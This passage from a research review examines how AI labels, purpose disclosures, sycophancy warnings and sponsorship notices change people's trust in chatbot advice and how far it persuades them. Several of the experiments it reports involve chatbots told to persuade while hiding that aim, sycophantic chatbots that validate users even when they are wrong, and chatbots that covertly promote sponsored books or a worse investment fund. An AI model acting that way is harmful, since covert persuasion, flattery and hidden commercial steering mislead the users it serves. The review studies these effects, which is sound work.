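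Here too, people's opinions of a source did not fully match how they acted on its advice. Investors rated the AI model least credible, but the clearest drop in how far they moved towards a forecast was for analysts who used AI, who ranked second for credibility. Women rated their trust in AI slightly below the middle of the scale but moved towards the AI model's forecast more readily than men did. Dew (2024), in *Do consumers trust AI-generated advice?*, proposes one reason, that AI lacks the gender biases of human advisers.

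Another of their experiments came closer to testing an AI label against no label. In it, 600 investors saw the forecast without a source, gave their estimates, and only then learned who had made it. They found the forecast less credible after learning that it came from an AI. But they had already used it by then, so the result shows a drop in their opinion of the forecast rather than in their use of it.

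*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), by researchers at HEC Paris and Goethe University Frankfurt, compares how real customers of a German savings bank responded to investment advice from an AI alone and from an AI and a human banker together. The banker's involvement made the advice more persuasive, according to HEC Paris' *Adding a human touch makes the AI financial advice more persuasive* (2025). Bankers can correct an AI, so the advice itself might have been better. The researchers therefore also ran an online experiment in which everyone received the AI's advice and only the description of the adviser differed. They conclude that the banker's involvement helped largely because customers felt more comfortable deciding when a human had taken part.

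The bank and forecast experiments suggest that describing advice as more human can make people follow it more. Mentioning a doctor did not have this effect in Reis and colleagues' experiments. Perhaps bank customers valued having a banker they could hold to account, which a line of text about a doctor did not give readers.

### A chatbot people admired but did not follow

In one recent experiment, people thought much more highly of the AI adviser than of the human one, but acted no differently. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of any winnings they would give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision by text chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The researchers truthfully told everyone who had an adviser whether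 it was an AI or a human. The results cover 572 people, including the human advisers.

Participants rated the chatbot as far more trustworthy (d = 0.92) and more rational (d = 0.98) than the human advisers, and its advice as more convincing (d = 0.91). These differences are about four times the size of the average penalty against AI, and in the opposite direction. Yet people who had talked to the chatbot chose to give £25.80 on average, compared with £28.30 after a human's advice and £30.40 with no advice. The differences between these amounts are not statistically significant.

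The experiment cannot isolate the effect of knowing the source, because the chatbot and the human advisers behaved differently. The chatbot wrote about 525 words per conversation and the humans about 65. It also gave facts about the charity and reasons for its recommendation more often, and it endorsed the participant's own plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the humans. These differences probably explain much of why the chatbot was rated higher. Only 64% of the people with a human adviser believed they were talking to a human, but the donation results were the same when Maier and colleagues looked at that group alone.

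The donation figures are also less precise than Gallegos and colleagues' results. The published averages and intervals are consistent with people giving up to about £8 less, or £3 more, after the chatbot's advice than after a human's. Neither kind of adviser clearly changed donations, so there was little influence that a belief about the source could have increased or reduced.

The recommendations help explain why the ratings did not carry over to donations. When advisers suggested a sum, the chatbot's averaged £36.70 and the humans' £35.90. The same model gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 trials when asked for its own decision outside a conversation, so in conversation it seems to have adapted to the person it was advising. Participants may have based their ratings on how thorough and agreeable the adviser was, and their donations on the sum they already had in mind. Their first, non-binding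 choice strongly predicted their final one.

### Why opinions and actions differ

The content of advice usually matters more than its source. In Gallegos and colleagues' experiment, reading the message moved people by almost 10 points, while changing the label moved them by about 1 at most. They suggest that factual, logical writing is persuasive whoever wrote it, and expect an AI label to reduce persuasion more when the text imitates a personal human appeal. Landes, Francis and Everett similarly found, in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, that people rated human advisers on everyday moral dilemmas as more trustworthy but found AI advice just as persuasive.

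People can follow AI advice more than human advice when the AI's arguments are strong enough. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, had people choose between two index funds, one of which was always the better deal. A chatbot increased correct choices by over 20 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and reduced them by almost 30 when it promoted the worse one. Human advisers with a financial incentive shifted choices in the same directions, but by less. The chatbot and the advisers each made their own arguments, so the chatbot probably had more influence because its arguments were more persuasive.

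If content explains the gap, the source should matter most when readers have little content to judge. The stock market experiment fits this prediction, since nobody can check next year's return and the forecast came with only a brief rationale. The Osaka students saw only a number, and they treated the two sources differently, although in ChatGPT's favour. Musso's investment game does not fit. Its participants seem to have received a recommended amount with no argument, yet they shifted towards the advice equally whether it came from the AI or the human. So persuasive content cannot be the only explanation for the gap.

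Many people may also prefer humans only weakly. In Musso's first experiment, the average preference was less than 7 points from indifference on a 100-point scale, and the few people with strong preferences did act on them. Experience with the advice can also change people's minds. Penn Today reports that people who at first resisted a chatbot's ethical advice became more accepting after seeing its quality. Merkle thinks his participants chose as they did because they were unsure what the AI could do until they saw its recommendations. A weak preference would produce a small average difference on a questionnaire but have little effect once someone has seen the advice. But this explanation does not work for Maier and colleagues' chatbot, which people preferred by a wide margin.

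The survey questions may create part of the gap. People asked which adviser they prefer compare an AI with a human, but people who receive advice from one of them compare it with their own judgement. Suppose someone would rate a human adviser 7 out of 10, an AI 6 and their own knowledge of investing 4. They would say they prefer the human, yet have good reason to follow either. Musso's results support this explanation, because people's stated intention to take advice from a given source predicted their behaviour better than their preference between the two sources did. Intention and preference were also associated with different psychological factors.

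Merkle's experiments suggest that comparing advisers can affect behaviour as well as survey answers. People avoided the AI when they had to choose an adviser but followed it when they already had its recommendation. An AI label might therefore influence where people go for advice more than whether they follow advice they already have. Comparison cannot fully explain the label's effect, though, because Reis and colleagues showed each participant only one label and advice labelled as AI still received lower ratings.

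People also misjudge how much AI advice influences them. The Decoder's *ChatGPT influences users' judgment more than people think* describes an experiment in which a chatbot's moral advice changed people's judgements even when they knew it came from a chatbot, about as much as advice presented as coming from a human moral adviser. Yet 80% of participants believed that the advice would not influence them. People who say in a survey that they would be wary of an AI's advice may therefore still follow it.

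Beliefs about AI affect behaviour in some cases. Lancaster University's *Why relying on AI may lead to poor decision making* describes an experiment in which people tried to tell real faces from synthetic ones. Those with a more positive view of AI did worse when they had AI guidance, but attitudes to AI made no such difference when the guidance came from a human. Fu and Hanaki found that students relied more on whichever source they thought would be more accurate at the task. That belief is narrower than a general liking for humans or machines, and it is the most relevant one when deciding whether to follow advice. An AI label alone can change it only through what people already assume about AI.

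## Labels, warnings and stated purposes in a live chat

People in a chat window rarely need a label to know that they are talking to a machine. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked participants whom they had just been talking to, 98% of those who had seen no label said it was an AI chatbot, compared with 99% of those who had seen one. Almost 30% of the unlabelled group wrongly remembered seeing an AI label. Participants could probably tell it was an AI from its polished, fact-filled replies.

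Notices that tell people something new are more likely to change how much they rely on a chatbot, but the results are mixed. A card stating the chatbot's purpose roughly halved the chatbot's influence, while warnings about flattery and disclosures of a commercial interest had little effect.

### The plain label

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ran their experiment in the last week of July 2026, days before the EU's duty to identify chatbots took effect. Each participant discussed one of 60 British policy proposals with a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, which the researchers introduced as outreach from a campaign for the policy. They instructed it to persuade people with facts, studies and expert opinion, without revealing that it was trying to. The instructions and proposals came from an earlier British experiment. The researchers chose the most effective instructions and proposals on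 which people had been fairly easy to persuade, so the label had a large persuasive effect to counter.

One group of 509 people saw an ordinary chat window. A second group of 494 first saw a card with the EU's "AI generated" badge and a sentence saying that their conversation partner "is an AI chatbot, not a person". They could not move on for at least ten seconds, and banners above and below the chat repeated the message throughout the conversation. A third group saw a card that also stated the chatbot's purpose.

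Average support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and by 13.1 points with one. The half-point gap is probably unrelated to the label, because the labelled group happened to start 1.7 points lower and people who started lower tended to move further. After adjusting for starting views, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimated the difference at 0.06 points.

Their equivalence test combines two tests. One checks whether the data are compatible with the label lowering persuasion by 3.7 points or more, and the other checks whether they are compatible with the label raising it by that much. The label counts as practically equivalent to no label only if the data rule out both. Each test allows a 5% risk of error, so this is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval, which leaves out 5% at each end, lies entirely between −3.7 and 3.7. The interval ran from −1.97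 to 2.08, so the label met the criterion.

The 3.7-point limit is not very strict, because a label could have removed more than a quarter of the chatbot's effect and still passed the test. But the data would also have passed with a limit of 2.1 points, so the label is unlikely to have removed more than about a sixth of the effect.

The label did not change opinions of the chatbot either. Any effect on how warmly people felt towards it, or on how manipulative they found it, was smaller than the limits the researchers had set for those measures. People did notice the label, since 97.8% of those shown it remembered it afterwards.

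Ibrahim and colleagues found much the same result with advice about personal conflicts. Their plain banner changed each measure of trust, objectivity and quality by less than 0.08 standard deviations. It also had no detectable effect on whether people thought they had been in the right or wanted to make amends. Both teams recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Its members may recognise a chatbot sooner than most people, so a label could matter more to people who have rarely used a chatbot.

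### Bots that people took for humans

Disclosure can put customers off when it comes as a surprise. In an experiment from before ChatGPT, *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) studied sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial company. A chatbot that did not identify itself sold as much as proficient sales staff. When customers learned at the start of the call that they were speaking to a chatbot, purchases fell by about 80%. These customers were curt with the chatbot and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

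In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019), Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if they cooperate. Bots that people believed were human drew more cooperation than human players did, but this advantage disappeared when people knew they were playing against bots.

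In both cases the disclosure affected how people treated the other party. Someone may stay on the phone out of politeness to a salesperson, or cooperate because cheating another person feels unfair, and neither reason applies to a machine. A factual argument depends less on who makes it. Boissin, Costello and colleagues reported in 2025 that conversations with a chatbot weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories even when they thought it was human, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr summarise the effect as similar whether people believed they were talking to an AI or a person.

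The sales experiment also suggests that a label may make people leave a conversation, which the British experiment could not measure because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required everyone to complete at least two rounds. Of the 1,025 people who reached a card, only 15 left the study before the chat began, but these were paid participants with a reason to stay. People who get an unrequested message from a campaign can close the window, and a label might make more of them do so. The equivalence result applies to people who go on to have the conversation.

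### Stating the chatbot's purpose

The third group in the British experiment, 497 people, saw the same badge and sentence about the AI, but their card also had a highlighted box with the words "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion." In the box, people could also read which position the chatbot would argue for and that it had instructions not to admit this during the conversation. Below the box were the opening part of the actual instructions and a note that the chatbot would use facts, evidence, data and expert opinion to persuade them. People saw again in the chat banners that the chatbot's task was to change their opinion.

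Support for the policy rose by 6.3 points in this group. After adjustment, the rise was 6.8 points smaller than with the plain label (95% interval 4.4 to 9.3). Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also estimated the effect for each policy separately and found a reduction on all 60. Their method pulls each estimate towards the average, so this is weaker evidence than 60 independent confirmations, but it suggests that the result did not come from just a handful of topics.

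About 79% of people shown the card could later recall the disclosure, compared with nearly 98% of those shown the plain label. The researchers estimate that the card lowered persuasion by about 8.6 points among people who remembered it because they had seen it. They had not planned this analysis in advance.

The people who saw the card seem to have argued back more. They were more aware that somebody was trying to influence them (by 0.71 points on a 7-point scale) and reported more counterarguing in their heads (by 0.49). Phrases such as "I disagree" or "not convinced" appeared in 15.5% of their conversations, about twice the rate in the other two groups. They did not get noticeably angrier or leave early, and they wrote slightly more messages than the unlabelled group, 3.4 on average against 3.0.

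People who saw the disclosure rated the chatbot about 5 points colder on a 100-point scale, found the campaign's methods less acceptable and gave more support to penalties against the campaign. The plain label had none of these effects, so a campaign that has to choose between the two will prefer the label, even though it does not work.

It is less clear whether the card improved people's judgement, since it made the chatbot less persuasive on every policy. A public health agency giving accurate information might lose as much of its influence as a campaign using misleading figures. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr see this as a trade-off, since governments could also use chatbots to inform people.

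The researchers add that people may stop noticing such cards after seeing many of them, as often happens with website notices. They also point out that a purpose disclosure depends on what the organisation behind the chatbot chooses to report, and an organisation that wants to mislead people has an obvious reason to make its purpose sound harmless. They therefore argue that these disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

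### Warnings about flattery

A chatbot can mislead people even when nobody intended it to persuade them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied sycophancy, a system's tendency to agree with users and flatter them even when they are wrong. They found that it made people less inclined to act considerately towards others. For instance, people were less willing to repair a conflict after discussing it with a sycophantic chatbot.

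Ibrahim and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, tested whether a warning could undo this. Participants first identified a kind of dispute they had been through, such as excluding someone or interfering in someone else's business. They then exchanged eight messages about it with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their conduct as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable". Some participants saw no banner, some saw the plain banner, and the rest saw one of two warnings. One warning said that the chatbot might agree with and validate people even when they were wrong, and the other added that this had "negative impacts on people's social relationships and well-being".

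Both warnings slightly changed what people thought of the chatbot. Moral trust fell by 0.18 standard deviations with the shorter warning and 0.16 with the longer one. Perceived objectivity and trust in its performance each fell by 0.11 with either warning. People also said they were less likely to use it again, but they felt just as understood and validated by it.

The warnings had weaker effects on how people judged themselves. Their belief that they had been in the right fell by 0.08 standard deviations with the shorter warning and by 0.09 with the longer one, but neither drop was statistically significant. Willingness to apologise, make things better or change their own behaviour rose by 0.06 with the shorter warning and fell by 0.01 with the longer one.

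Ibrahim and colleagues describe this as a gap between perception and influence. The longer warning's result for willingness to make amends supports this well, because its interval excludes any improvement above 0.09 standard deviations. The gap is less certain for belief in being right. The drop of 0.09 is hardly smaller than the significant drop of 0.11 in perceived objectivity, and the intervals for the two warnings extend to drops of 0.19 and 0.20, beyond the team's limit of 0.15. The warnings may therefore have made people slightly more self-critical. Every participant also talked to the sycophantic chatbot, so the experiment cannot show how much it influenced them in the first place.

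Ibrahim and colleagues cite work by Marvel and Ju (2026) in which warning labels did not stop sycophantic chatbots from making people overconfident in political discussions.

People can trust a flattering chatbot less after a warning and still accept its verdict. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest this is because warnings affect people's considered opinion of the chatbot, while flattery works by making them feel understood, which the banners did not change. They point to older research in which flattery influenced people who recognised it as insincere. People also tend to think others are more easily influenced than they are, so they may believe the warning but assume it applies to someone else.

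The wording is also a problem, because a notice that the chatbot may agree with people "even when you are wrong" is useful mainly to people who can tell when they are wrong, and these participants had come for advice on whether they were. They see the same banner and get the same agreement whether they have behaved well or badly. The warning gives them a reason to ignore the chatbot's approval but no reason to change their own view, which was probably favourable to begin with.

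Simulations suggest that better reasoning would not fully solve this. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) modelled users who update their beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes, and found that a sycophantic chatbot could still lead them into false beliefs. Warning the simulated users did not eliminate the problem, according to PPC Land's *Always sycophantic chatbots deluded 50% of simulated users, MIT model finds*. Real people are not ideal reasoners, so the model cannot predict how often this happens to them. It does show that a warning can be insufficient even when users are neither vain nor inattentive.

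However, sycophancy does not always have the effect that the warnings are meant to prevent. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) examined conversations with an AI about 30 decision tasks. The model was more likely to agree with people than to disagree in all 30, and more likely to flatter them than to criticise them. Yet on average the conversations moved people away from the option they had first leaned towards. An agreeable chatbot can still raise considerations that someone had missed, and a warning that made people discount everything it wrote could lead them to dismiss those too.

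### Disclosing a commercial interest

Two experiments with consumer choices found little sign that people resist a chatbot meant to sell them something. One might expect such resistance if people resist a chatbot once they know it is meant to change their opinion.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to choose one from a catalogue of about 5,500. The researchers picked a fifth of the books at random as "sponsored". The share of people who chose a sponsored book was 26.8% when the chatbot listed those books first but described every book neutrally, and 61.2% when it was instructed to promote them.

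Another group was warned that the same promotional chatbot would promote some of the products, and saw a "Sponsored" label beside each of those books. In this group 55.5% chose a sponsored book, 5.7 percentage points fewer than in the group without the notices, but the difference is not statistically significant. The published standard errors imply a range from about 1 point more to 12 points fewer, so the notices may have had a moderate effect that the experiment was too small to establish. The two groups also took part at least two weeks apart, which makes the comparison a little less reliable.

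The notices did not make the promotion obvious. Salvi and colleagues asked people which books the chatbot had favoured and scored them on the proportion of their answers that were correct, with zero for anyone who had noticed no bias. The average score was 17.9% without the notices and only 35.1% with them, even though the labels identified the sponsored books. Participants could also give up their book for a dollar. After the researchers explained the whole experiment, the share who wanted to keep their book fell by about 5 percentage points. It fell just as much among people who had already seen the labels, so they evidently learned something from the explanation that they had not learned from the labels.

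In the other experiment, by Greubel and colleagues, people chose between two index funds that differed only in fees. The first charged 2 units on each purchase and 9% of the final value, while the second charged 6 units and 3%. The second was better for someone who invested 100 units in each period, because 94 × 0.97 is about 91 and 98 × 0.91 is about 89. The first was better for someone who invested less than about 67 units. Without advice, 63.7% of people chose the better fund.

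In one version, the researchers presented the chatbot simply as an AI adviser. In another, they presented it as a service of the investor's bank, and another participant played the bank. That participant earned a £2.50 bonus if the investor chose the fund the chatbot was promoting. Investors knew that the bonus depended on their choice, but not how large it was or which fund would trigger it.

| Share of investors choosing the better fund | Neutral chatbot | Bank's chatbot |
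|---|---|---|
| Chatbot promoted the better fund | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Chatbot promoted the worse fund | 34.4% | 35.2% |

Greubel and colleagues predicted that people would be more sceptical of the bank's chatbot, but the results do not support this. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, the bank's interest made a difference of 0.8 percentage points, with a standard error of 4. The disclosure could therefore have protected some people, but not most of those the chatbot misled.

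### Why one disclosure worked better

These experiments measured different things, but dividing the change each notice made by the chatbot's effect without the notice puts their results on a rough common scale. For the books, the chatbot's effect is the rise compared with a chatbot that gave neutral descriptions. For the funds, it is how far the share of people who chose well fell, compared with the share without advice, when the chatbot promoted the worse fund.

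| Notice | Share of the chatbot's influence removed | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Plain AI label, policy chat | 0% | −20% to 19% |
| Purpose disclosure, policy chat | 54% | 35% to 73% |
| "Sponsored" labels and warning, books | 17% | −3% to 36% |
| Bank's interest, funds | 3% | −24% to 29% |

A negative figure means the chatbot's influence grew. The ranges are somewhat too narrow because they leave out the uncertainty in the chatbot's original effect. Even so, the purpose disclosure probably reduced the chatbot's influence more than either commercial notice did.

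One likely reason is how precisely people knew what to guard against. Investors learned that the bank had an interest but not which fund it favoured. They might have guessed that the chatbot was recommending the fund that paid the bank, but for about half of them it was recommending the better fund, so rejecting its advice would have been a mistake. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's card named the position in advance and stated as fact that the chatbot would push for it.

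Precision cannot be the whole explanation, because the "Sponsored" labels also identified the promoted books. The labels did not disclose how the chatbot promoted them. Salvi and colleagues analysed the conversations and found that the tactics most strongly associated with choosing a sponsored book were adding caveats to the alternatives and describing them flatly. A label on one book does not alert users that the chatbot is underselling the other four. In some conversations the chatbot presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality. People also see "Sponsored" beside search results every day, usually without harm, while few will have read a chatbot's instructions to change their mind and hide the attempt.

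Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's card combined the goal, the method and the concealment, so their experiment cannot show which of these mattered. The concealment may have mattered a good deal, because people who learn that a chatbot was told to hide its aim have reason to doubt its honesty as well as its neutrality. If concealment was the main factor, a campaign that used an openly persuasive chatbot could disclose this honestly and lose much less influence.

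People also differed in what they could do if they distrusted the chatbot. Someone with a view on a policy can simply keep it. Someone choosing a book has to pick something, often from the five that the chatbot has just suggested, and a sponsored book may suit them well. An investor who distrusts the bank's chatbot still has to work out the fees. This explanation is weakened, however, by the fact that 87.7% of people who invested 67 units or more chose the better fund without advice, so most of them could apparently manage without the chatbot. When the bank's chatbot promoted the worse fund, the figure fell to 47.9%. Greubel and colleagues suspect that many of these investors just look for the lowest management fee, which happened to be right for them. If so, they couldn't have explained why their choice was right when the chatbot recommended the other fund.

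Part of the difference may also come from what the studies measured. In the policy experiment people reported their opinions, and after reading that a chatbot was meant to change their mind, some may have reported less change than they felt, to avoid looking gullible. The extra disagreement in the chat logs suggests that the resistance went beyond answers to the final questionnaire, but it does not rule out such underreporting. The book buyers and investors expected their choices to affect what they received, so choosing differently just to look independent would have meant giving up something they wanted. A purpose card might therefore change what people buy less than it changed the opinions they reported.

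## Effects on unlabelled replies and on those who disclose

The experiments described so far measured how a label affects the text or chatbot that carries it, but labels can also affect how readers see unlabelled text. If a website labels only some of its AI content, readers may conclude that a human wrote or checked the rest. People who disclose that they used AI may also lose trust to competitors who don't, which gives them a reason to stop disclosing it.

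### What readers infer from a missing label

The idea that labelling some content makes unlabelled content more believable comes from research on fact-checking. In *The implied truth effect* (2020), Pennycook, Bear and colleagues put warnings on some fake news headlines and found that people then believed the headlines without warnings slightly more. On a scale from 0 to 1, the warnings in the first experiment lowered belief in the marked headlines by 0.032 and raised belief in the others by 0.011, according to Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan's *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (2026). Both effects grew when the warnings were more prominent, but the rise stayed about a third the size of the drop. Adding "Verified" labels counteracted the rise. Explaining the labelling policy did not remove it, according to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026). In *There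 are lots of ways to label AI content*, First Draft asks whether labels on manipulated media could have a similar "implied un-manipulated effect".

Readers can reasonably take a missing AI label as some evidence that a person wrote the post, but how much depends on how many AI posts the site labels. If 50 of a site's 100 posts are written by AI and the site labels 40 of them, only 10 of the 60 unlabelled posts (17%) come from AI. If it labels just 10, the figure is 40 out of 90 (44%), and readers learn little from a missing label. In either case, it would be a mistake to take an unlabelled post as true, because a site can apply AI labels without checking any facts, whereas fact-check warnings at least involve someone checking some of the posts.

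### Tests with images

Pawelczyk and colleagues tested AI labels in a preregistered experiment in April 2025. They showed 877 German Instagram users 12 mock posts, mostly about politics. Six posts had real news photographs and six had images generated or altered with AI. One group saw no labels. In the other two groups, three of the six AI images, picked at random, carried a label reading either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Participants rated whether the event in each image had taken place.

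Either label lowered belief in the image it was attached to by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the groups with labels, belief in the unlabelled images was 0.019 higher (95% interval 0.006 to 0.031), about a fifth the size of the direct effect.

Part of that rise did no harm, because people were right to believe the real photographs more. Belief in those rose by 0.024, which was statistically significant. Belief in unlabelled AI images rose by 0.011, which chance could explain. The experiment was too small to show whether the two increases differ, so we can't tell from it whether partial labelling makes people believe more fakes.

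Even if the average figure applied to fakes, the labels did more good than harm in this experiment, because a labelled fake lost about five times as much belief as an unlabelled one gained. At that ratio, a platform would have to miss about five AI images for each one it labelled before the added belief in unlabelled fakes cancelled the benefit. The ratio probably doesn't hold everywhere, since people who rarely see labels have less reason to take a missing one as a sign that an image is real.

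Other experiments found different amounts of spillover. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* describes two surveys with 11,044 people, in which partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic. Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong (2025), in *It Works When It Works*, found almost no total effect on unlabelled AI images. They attribute this to two reactions that cancelled out: labels on some images made later ones look more authentic, but also made people more sceptical. The balance between these reactions could easily differ from one site to another.

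Spillover from AI labels may also make people worse at spotting falsehoods that involve no AI. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, had 1,354 people in the US and the EU judge news posts with images. When some posts carried AI labels, people were worse at recognising false claims beside real photographs. The researchers suggest that people may have taken a missing label as a sign of truth, or that looking out for AI may have distracted them from older tricks, such as using a real photograph out of context. The results slightly favour distraction, because if people had taken unlabelled posts as true, they should also have believed more of the true claims beside real photographs, and they did not.

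### Whether the effect carries over to text

It is uncertain how far these results apply to text. An AI-generated photograph of an event is some evidence that the event never happened, while a machine can write a true sentence as easily as a false one. A missing label should therefore affect belief in a text less than belief in an image. But people often look for visual mistakes in AI images, such as missing fingers. Good AI text has few such clues, so readers may depend more on the label.

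Long, Oyewole and colleagues (2025), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, found that people rated health posts with no notice about as credible as posts that explicitly denied using AI. This suggests that spillover from labelled to unlabelled text is limited. If readers already assume that a human wrote an unlabelled post, labels on other posts can hardly strengthen that assumption, and a "human-made" label, which Pawelczyk and colleagues propose as a counterpart to "Verified", might add little.

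Surrounding texts can affect trust, though. Jakesch, French and colleagues (2019) showed people Airbnb profiles that humans had written and labelled some as AI-written. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, the label lowered trust only when people believed they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles. This result concerns the labelled profiles rather than the unlabelled ones, but it shows that readers compare texts with each other.

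EU law exempts AI-written articles from labelling if an editor has checked them, so readers who assume that a human wrote every unlabelled article will often be wrong. Where publishers obey the law, readers can infer only that a human wrote or checked the article.

The problem hardly arises in a chat window, because every reply comes from the same chatbot. It matters more in emails, forum answers and customer service messages, where a person may have pasted in a chatbot's reply without saying so.

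### The cost of admitting to AI use

In *The transparency dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) studied trust in the person who uses AI rather than ratings of the text. They ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Across tasks ranging from communications and analytics to art, participants consistently placed less trust in those who disclosed using AI. Schilke and Reimann attribute this to a loss of legitimacy, roughly the sense that somebody is doing a job in a proper and accepted way. Neither rewording the disclosure nor making it compulsory prevented the loss of trust, so a legal duty to disclose would not protect the people who comply with it from being trusted less.

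Long and colleagues instead studied an institution, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency. In December 2024 they showed 1,500 US adults four real health posts from the CDC's Instagram account that, as far as the researchers knew, involved no AI. Some participants saw a badge and caption labelling the message as AI-generated or AI-edited, some saw a denial of AI use, and some saw no notice. A final group also saw no notice, but after the last post the researchers told them that, according to news reports, the CDC had been using AI for such messages and had decided not to disclose it.

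Disclosure at the start lowered the credibility of the messages by 0.18 points on a 7-point scale, and the label "edited by AI" did no better than "generated by AI". Disclosure at the start lowered trust in the CDC by only 0.01 points, while late discovery lowered it by 0.51 points. People who saw the disclosure at the start rated the CDC only 0.11 points more transparent than people who saw none, a difference that chance could explain.

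People also learned slightly less from posts with an AI notice. Long and colleagues describe the loss as 17% less information retained, but the figure matches a 17% fall in the odds of a correct answer. Since participants got 79% of the questions right on average, that is a drop of only two or three percentage points. The badge itself probably didn't distract people, because those who saw a similar badge denying AI use learned as much as those who saw none. Disclosure did not detectably change how often people clicked a link for more information.

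The two sets of results differ on whether early disclosure harms the discloser. Four posts are unlikely to change an established agency's reputation, whereas participants who know little about the person they are judging may give the use of AI more weight. People may also expect an individual to do their own work, but not mind how an agency produces its posts.

*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) compared news articles that had no disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed account of how the newsroom had used AI. It concluded that some disclosures avoid the dilemma of losing trust by being open about AI use. About two thirds of participants preferred the detailed version, and most of those who preferred one line wanted the option of seeing more.

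### Silence and the risk of exposure

These drawbacks of disclosure give people a reason to hide their use of AI, particularly when the result is good enough to pass as human work. Participants in Long and colleagues' experiment did not suspect AI when nobody mentioned it. Spillover is another reason to hide it, since labels on other people's texts may make an unlabelled text slightly more credible. As more people fail to disclose their use of AI, readers can infer less from a missing label about who wrote a text.

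The usual argument for disclosure is that being found out does more damage. Long and colleagues' results support this, and in an article from the University of Arizona, Schilke and Reimann report that later exposure erodes trust more than disclosure does. But disclosure is sure to do some damage, while exposure may never happen. As a rough illustration, suppose the CDC cared equally about a point of message credibility and a point of trust. It would lose about 0.19 points by disclosing and 0.51 if exposed, so it would lose less on average by staying silent unless the chance of exposure was above roughly 37%.

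The chance of exposure grows with each undisclosed post. If each post carried an independent 2% risk of revealing the practice, an organisation that published 50 would have a 64% chance of exposure. But an organisation that discloses loses some credibility on every post, while exposure might damage its reputation only once. The argument for disclosure is therefore strongest for organisations with a reputation to protect and many people who know how they work, and weakest for anonymous accounts.

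The late-discovery result may also overstate the usual harm from exposure. Just before they rated the agency, participants read about a deliberate decision to conceal AI use and news coverage of it. A reader who merely recognises a chatbot's style in an email might react less strongly. Hidden marks that software can detect should make exposure more likely, although some are easy to remove. Höltervennhoff and colleagues note that taking a screenshot strips an image's metadata.

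### Avoiding labelled content

People can also respond to an AI label by skipping the reply. They then avoid acting on its mistakes, but get no benefit if it is right.

*The paradox of AI content labeling* (Gong, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of avoidance in two experiments with 760 people, using short videos in the style of the Chinese platforms Bilibili and Douyin. Participants saw no label, a clear label ("Content generated by AI") or an ambiguous one ("Suspected AI, please verify"). They then rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they intended to avoid or reject similar content.

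The ambiguous label raised average avoidance from 3.37 without a label to 4.05 in the first experiment (d = 0.57), and from 3.23 to 4.45 in the second (d = 0.88). The clear label made no statistically significant difference in either, though its estimated effect in the first (d = 0.25) means a small increase remains possible. People who saw the ambiguous label also reported more discomfort and confusion, which Gong and colleagues think drove the avoidance. Viewers had a reason for doubt that they had to resolve themselves, and scrolling on was much easier.

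Participants only stated their intentions about videos, and nobody recorded whether they skipped any. The result is most relevant to platforms that have to guess whether a post came from AI. It is less relevant to chatbot providers, which have no reason to write "suspected" because they know their replies came from AI.

There is less evidence on whether people avoid labelled text. The label on Wang and colleagues' news article slightly reduced readers' interest in learning more about the policy, but Long and colleagues' disclosures did not reduce clicks. *See, trust, and interact* (Chen, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested 60 Chinese high school students and found that a simple label on the images in news posts reduced trust and willingness to share, while a label on AI accounts that replied to other users' posts raised trust. Each group had only about 20 students, so both results need to be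 replicated.

### Whether labels lose force with repetition

People who see a label every day might stop noticing it, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr fear for their purpose card, or they might notice it and no longer care. If they overlook the labels, they should also stop drawing conclusions from missing ones. But a missing label could become more reassuring over time if people come to rely on labels to identify AI content, including when the platform has failed to detect an AI text.

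The experiments in this section do not test either possibility. Chen and colleagues tracked students' eye movements and found that a simple label drew attention, but each student saw only 12 items. Participants in Pawelczyk and colleagues' study typically finished in about ten minutes. Outside the laboratory, labels may not get much attention. Höltervennhoff and colleagues held focus groups with 18 people in late 2024 and early 2025. Most reported that AI labels had played no significant part in their time online, and some had never heard of them.

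Labelling errors could also make labels less effective over time. Many focus group members expected to lose confidence in a labelling system after seeing it mislabel images, a few of them after a single mistake. However, people often mispredict their own behaviour.

Schilke and Reimann consider it unclear whether the loss of trust in people who disclose AI use will fade as such use becomes ordinary, and Long and colleagues call for studies that follow people over time. Such a study could show the same people labelled and unlabelled replies, some of them wrong, for several months and record at intervals whether they still notice the labels and which replies they follow.

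## Whether a label helps people reject wrong answers

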